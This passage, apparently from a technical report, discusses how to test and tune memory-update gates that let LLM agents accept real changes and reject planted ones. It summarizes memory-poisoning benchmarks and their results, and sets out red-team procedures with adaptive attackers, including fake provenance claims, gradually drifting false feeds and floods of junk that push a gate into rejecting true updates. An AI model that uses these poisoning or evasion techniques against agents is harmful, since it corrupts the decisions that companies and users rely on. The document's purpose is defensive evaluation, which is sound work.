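An update can be real or planted, abrupt or gradual, and can come from a high-ranked or a low-ranked source. A full test includes all eight combinations. For a purchasing agent they might be:

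| Update | High-ranked source | Low-ranked source |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, real | The company's registry lists a supplier's new bank account | The supplier emails its new account |
| Abrupt, planted | A thief alters the registry | A thief emails a false account |
| Gradual, real | Prices on paid invoices creep up | Sellers' quotes creep up with the copper price |
| Gradual, planted | A hijacked price feed drifts upward | Two hostile accounts raise their quotes a little each day |

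The real and planted versions should use the same words. For example, the same email can appear in two runs, with the simulated supplier changing banks in only one. The agent also needs something to check, such as a simulated phone line, that gives different answers in the two runs, because identical emails give the gate no way to distinguish them.

If real and planted updates are worded differently, a gate can score well just by recognizing the style. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) had ChatGPT look for hidden instructions in their attack emails. It caught 85 percent of the emails written as orders but only 6 percent of those that made the same request politely.

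Source labels can also reveal which memories are planted. In Karunanidhi's first tests, every memory labeled untrusted was planted. He then built a version in which about 94 percent of the untrusted memories were genuine, and his stricter weighting still raised accuracy from 32 to 70 percent. But none of those genuine memories held an answer to a test question, so excluding them removed nothing the agent needed. A test of both real and planted changes should include true updates from low-ranked sources, and the agent should need those updates to answer correctly.

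The updates should arrive in one long run, mixed with routine information, because a falsehood that the agent accepts early can affect how it judges later claims. Some attacks should coincide with a real change. For each of the eight kinds, the designer should report:

- *Acceptance*: the share of updates the agent accepted by a deadline. An update on hold counts as not accepted.
- *Delay*: the time to acceptance, along with the share the agent never accepted. An average over accepted updates alone would improve if the gate refused all the hard cases.
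- *Damage*: the money lost by acting on a false belief or keeping an outdated one. Korycki and Krawczyk's measure of how much performance a detector loses under attack covers only the first of these.

A gradual change has no single moment of acceptance, so the test should record the daily gap between the agent's estimate and the truth.

### Real changes that agents miss

People often reveal a change without announcing it. For example, a user who bikes to work every day might mention months later that he has broken his leg, and then ask for help planning his commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, with three questions about each. The best existing system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, and the next best language model answered 31 percent correctly. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, a prototype from the same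 researchers. A "direct" change gives a new value for the same fact, such as a new home city, while a "knock-on" change, like the broken leg, affects a different fact.

| What the question does | Gemini, direct | Gemini, knock-on | CUPMEM, direct | CUPMEM, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Assumes that the old belief holds | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
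| Depends on the new belief without mentioning it | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

When asked directly, Gemini usually identified a belief as outdated, but it accepted the premise of most questions that assumed the old belief was still true. An auditor who only asks the agent what it believes will therefore miss many failures.

Wrong answers often followed a successful search. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 78 percent of the questions that assumed the old belief, but still got 99 percent of those wrong. When LightMem found the entry that a new message had made outdated, it marked that entry for an update only 3.3 percent of the time.

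When a new message arrives, CUPMEM identifies the older memories it invalidates. This raised the overall score on the *STALE* benchmark from 9 to 68 percent with the same small language model, GPT-4o mini. A planted remark about a broken leg might invalidate a true memory as easily as a genuine remark would, but *STALE* contains no attacks and so does not test for this.

An outdated fact can also mislead a model whose prompt includes the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact lowered accuracy to 45 percent for Qwen2.5 and 88 percent for Qwen3. All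 50 errors repeated the outdated fact.

The "new" facts in this test are mostly invented. One says that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, replacing a statement that names the play's real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. A model that still answered Beaumarchais failed, although the same answer to the same statements would have passed a test of planted falsehoods. Poikarayil and colleagues accept that the familiarity of the old facts may explain part of the effect.

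### Security against usefulness

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on an agent that answers questions about health records. The attacks tried to make the agent use one patient's records for another. The gate gave each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o mini as the model, all 23 candidates scored 0.4 or less, and the gate refused them all, including legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were attacks.

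Adjusting the threshold would not have helped in the Gemini run. Every accepted memory, honest or planted, scored exactly 1.0, and no refused memory scored above 0.4, so any threshold between those values gives the same result. The researchers leave tests that mix honest and hostile use to future work.

Torres and colleagues measured both the security and the usefulness of the same gates. They fed five memory agents a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar events, in which some deadlines and meetings moved, and then tried 16 attack scenarios. With no gate, the agents stored 98 percent of the planted memories, and these changed the agents' behavior about 60 percent of the time. The strictest gate scored each memory on seven points, such as its source and whether it contradicted other memories. It let through about 15 percent of attacks with three of the four language models but 77 percent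 with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. A second check at retrieval cut the overall success rate to under 12 percent for those three and about 20 percent for Llama.

The measured loss in usefulness is small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched a reference. But these scores average questions about facts that changed with questions about facts that didn't, so a gate could refuse several real changes and barely lower the average.

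The closest existing work to a joint test is by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*. It scores each memory manager (the model that decides what to store and retrieve) on ordinary inputs, real changes and attacks. An answer counts only if it is correct and the manager selected all the evidence it needed, up to date and free of planted content. These are the results with the small model Qwen3-4B:

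| Memory manager | Ordinary inputs | Real changes | Attacks | Attacked questions where planted content was selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no special training | 41% | 9% | 5% | 92% |
| Mem0 | 42% | 7% | 2% | 70% |
| A-Mem | 50% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Model trained on both kinds of update | 57% | 29% | 34% | 60% |

A fifth manager, the defense A-MemGuard, raised the score on attacks to 21 percent but lowered the score on ordinary inputs to 33 percent. Only the specially trained model beat the untrained one in all three columns. Its training data came from a single conversation into which the researchers had inserted changes and attacks.

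After real changes, Mem0 answered 49 percent of questions correctly, but it scored only 7 percent under the stricter scoring, which also required answers to rest on the right memories. An agent that gets the right answer from the wrong memory may fail on the next question.

In this test, every real change comes from the person it concerns, and every attack comes from text that the user did not write. The test therefore leaves out true corrections from low-ranked sources, the case in which Singh's Nous lost much of its accuracy. It also had only 47 attacked questions, so the 60 percent figure could be off by about 14 points in either direction.

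| Test | Real changes | Planted updates |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Poikarayil and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Sunil and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Torres and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in separate runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

None of the five compares abrupt with gradual changes or reports how long an agent takes to accept a real one.

### Pricing the two errors

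Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed updates are planted, and a gate blocks 90 percent of the planted updates and 5 percent of the honest ones. It blocks 18 planted updates and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 27 percent of the 67 blocked updates are planted.

The gate can still be well worth having. If accepting a false update does 50 times as much harm as refusing an honest one, and each mistaken refusal counts as one unit of harm, the two accepted attacks add 100 units and the 49 mistaken refusals add 49, for a total of 149. With no gate, the 20 attacks would add up to 1,000 units. Refusing every update would add up to 980. If the two errors are equally harmful, the gate results in 51 units of harm and having no gate results in only 20. The gate is better than no gate when a false update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. At 50 to 1, it is better as long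 as more than about one update in 900 is planted.

A gate that refuses only 5 percent of honest updates can still refuse every real change. Suppose that 40 of the 980 honest updates contradict something the agent believes and the other 940 only add routine information. A gate that refuses all 40 changes and 9 routine updates has refused 49 honest updates, or 5 percent, but those include all the updates that matter most. The designer should therefore report the refusal rate for real changes separately.

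The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on the kind of traffic the agent will see. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier version that measured a detector's false alarms only in sessions containing planted memories. In ordinary sessions, the detector raised an alarm whenever an agent looked something up in memory and then sent an email, which is normal for an office assistant.

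To choose a threshold, the designer can save the gate's score for every update in the joint test, then calculate the share of attacks accepted and the share of real changes refused at each possible threshold. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve. One gate is clearly better than another only if its curve is lower throughout. The next table shows points on this curve for the gate above, assuming that the scores of honest and planted updates follow bell curves with the same spread.

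| Honest updates refused | Attacks accepted, of 20 | Cost at 50 to 1 | Cost at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 11.3 | 566 | 57 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 284 | 37 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 149 | 59 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 148 | 103 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 215 | 198 |

The best setting refuses about 7 percent of honest updates at 50 to 1 and about 1 percent at 5 to 1. At 5 to 1, a gate that refuses 10 percent of honest updates is slightly worse than no gate.

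### What a clean score proves

Singh's source-capped rule accepted no false values in 400 simulated trials. If attacks actually succeeded 0.75 percent of the time, all 400 would still fail about one time in 20, so 0.75 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate. At that rate, an adversary making 100 independent attempts would have a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

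Repeating the same attack adds less evidence than trying a new one. Torres and colleagues ran each of their 16 scenarios five times. If a gate stopped all 80 attempts and the runs were independent, the upper bound on the share of attacks that get through would be 3.7 percent. If each scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 16 attempts and the bound would be 17 percent. Small samples of honest updates also leave wide uncertainty. A gate that refuses 2 real changes out of 40 could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent.

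The bound also applies only to the attacks tested. Singh's rule, for example, is still vulnerable to repeated false claims about attributes with many possible values.

For this reason, some of the attacks should come from people who know how the gate works. Louck tested four versions of each scenario: a harmless one, a blatant attack, a disguised attack, and an attack by someone who knew the defense and wrote fake confirmations into the untrusted text. The defense resisted the last kind because it ignores any claims in a text about that text's origin. The attacks tested by Torres and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues did not adapt to the defenses, so their success rates are closer to a minimum.

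A test against an informed adversary could go as follows.

1. Give the testers the gate's rules, thresholds and source rankings, and a copy to practice on.
2. Set a budget of accounts, messages and weeks, based on the designer's written statement of what an adversary can do.
3. Let the testers change the wording, timing and source after each refusal, or split a claim into harmless-looking pieces.
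4. Record how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.
5. After any repair to the gate, run the honest updates again along with attacks that the designer has not seen.

The last step matters because the easiest way to stop a newly discovered attack is to refuse everything that resembles it. The testers should also try to make the gate reject true updates, for example by sending so much junk in a supplier's name that the agent starts rejecting the supplier's real messages.

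### Monitoring the gate in use

Once the agent is in use, nobody knows the correct decision for most updates. The company can still track refusals by source, refused updates that later prove true, and accepted updates that the company later reverses.

Refusals are fairly easy to audit. Bhowmik ran four defenses on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One, which used a language model to decide whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved, dropped 2.2 percent of the memories it judged, and 15 percent of questions lost at least one. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a reason in the content to distrust only 2. Accuracy did not measurably change, so testing only the answers would have missed these refusals. A refusal rate of zero can mean that a defense isn't checking anything. Another of the four, which blocks text from anyone but the user, never refused anything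 because the conversations didn't record where text came from and the system treated all of it as the user's.

Accepted attacks are much harder to find by sampling. In the example with 1,000 updates, the gate accepts 933, of which 2 are planted. A random sample of 50 has about a 10 percent chance of including one. The company should instead check accepted updates with large consequences, and regularly send the agent its own false updates and true changes to see how it handles them. Reversals also take time to appear, so last month's number may be low only because nobody has noticed the errors yet. It is better to compare updates at the same age, for example by the share reversed within 90 days.

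The company should judge the threshold by borderline updates, not by the share of all refused updates that turn out to be honest. If accepting a planted update does 50 times as much harm as refusing an honest one, refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that an update is planted is at least 1 in 51. A gate may therefore be set correctly even if 96 percent of the updates it refuses are honest. The threshold is too strict if fewer than 1 in 51 of the updates it only just refused are attacks, and too loose if more than 1 in 51 of those it only just accepted are attacks. Showing that it is too strict takes about 150 borderline refusals in a row without an attack.

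| Reading | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals jump for one source | An attack, a real change or a new message format | Hold that source's updates and check a sample by another channel; leave the general threshold alone |
| Refusals jump for most sources at once | A real change in the world, or a fault in the gate | Look for outside evidence, and loosen the threshold only if the refused updates prove true |
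| Borderline refusals are almost never attacks | The threshold is too strict for the stakes | Loosen it for that kind of update |
| Reversals rise among updates of the same age | The threshold is too loose, or a channel is less secure than assumed | Tighten it for the channels involved and estimate their compromise probability again |
| Mistaken refusals and reversals both rise | The score no longer separates honest updates from planted ones | Add a new source of evidence, since moving the threshold only trades one error for the other |
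| The language model or memory system changes | The old test results may no longer apply | Repeat the joint test before the agent acts on new updates |

An adversary can try to influence these readings. A seller might send many true but odd-looking updates until the company notices that the gate keeps rejecting honest information and loosens the threshold, then plant a false one. The company should therefore set a separate threshold for each source and kind of update, and a person should approve any change that would let a single source do more damage.
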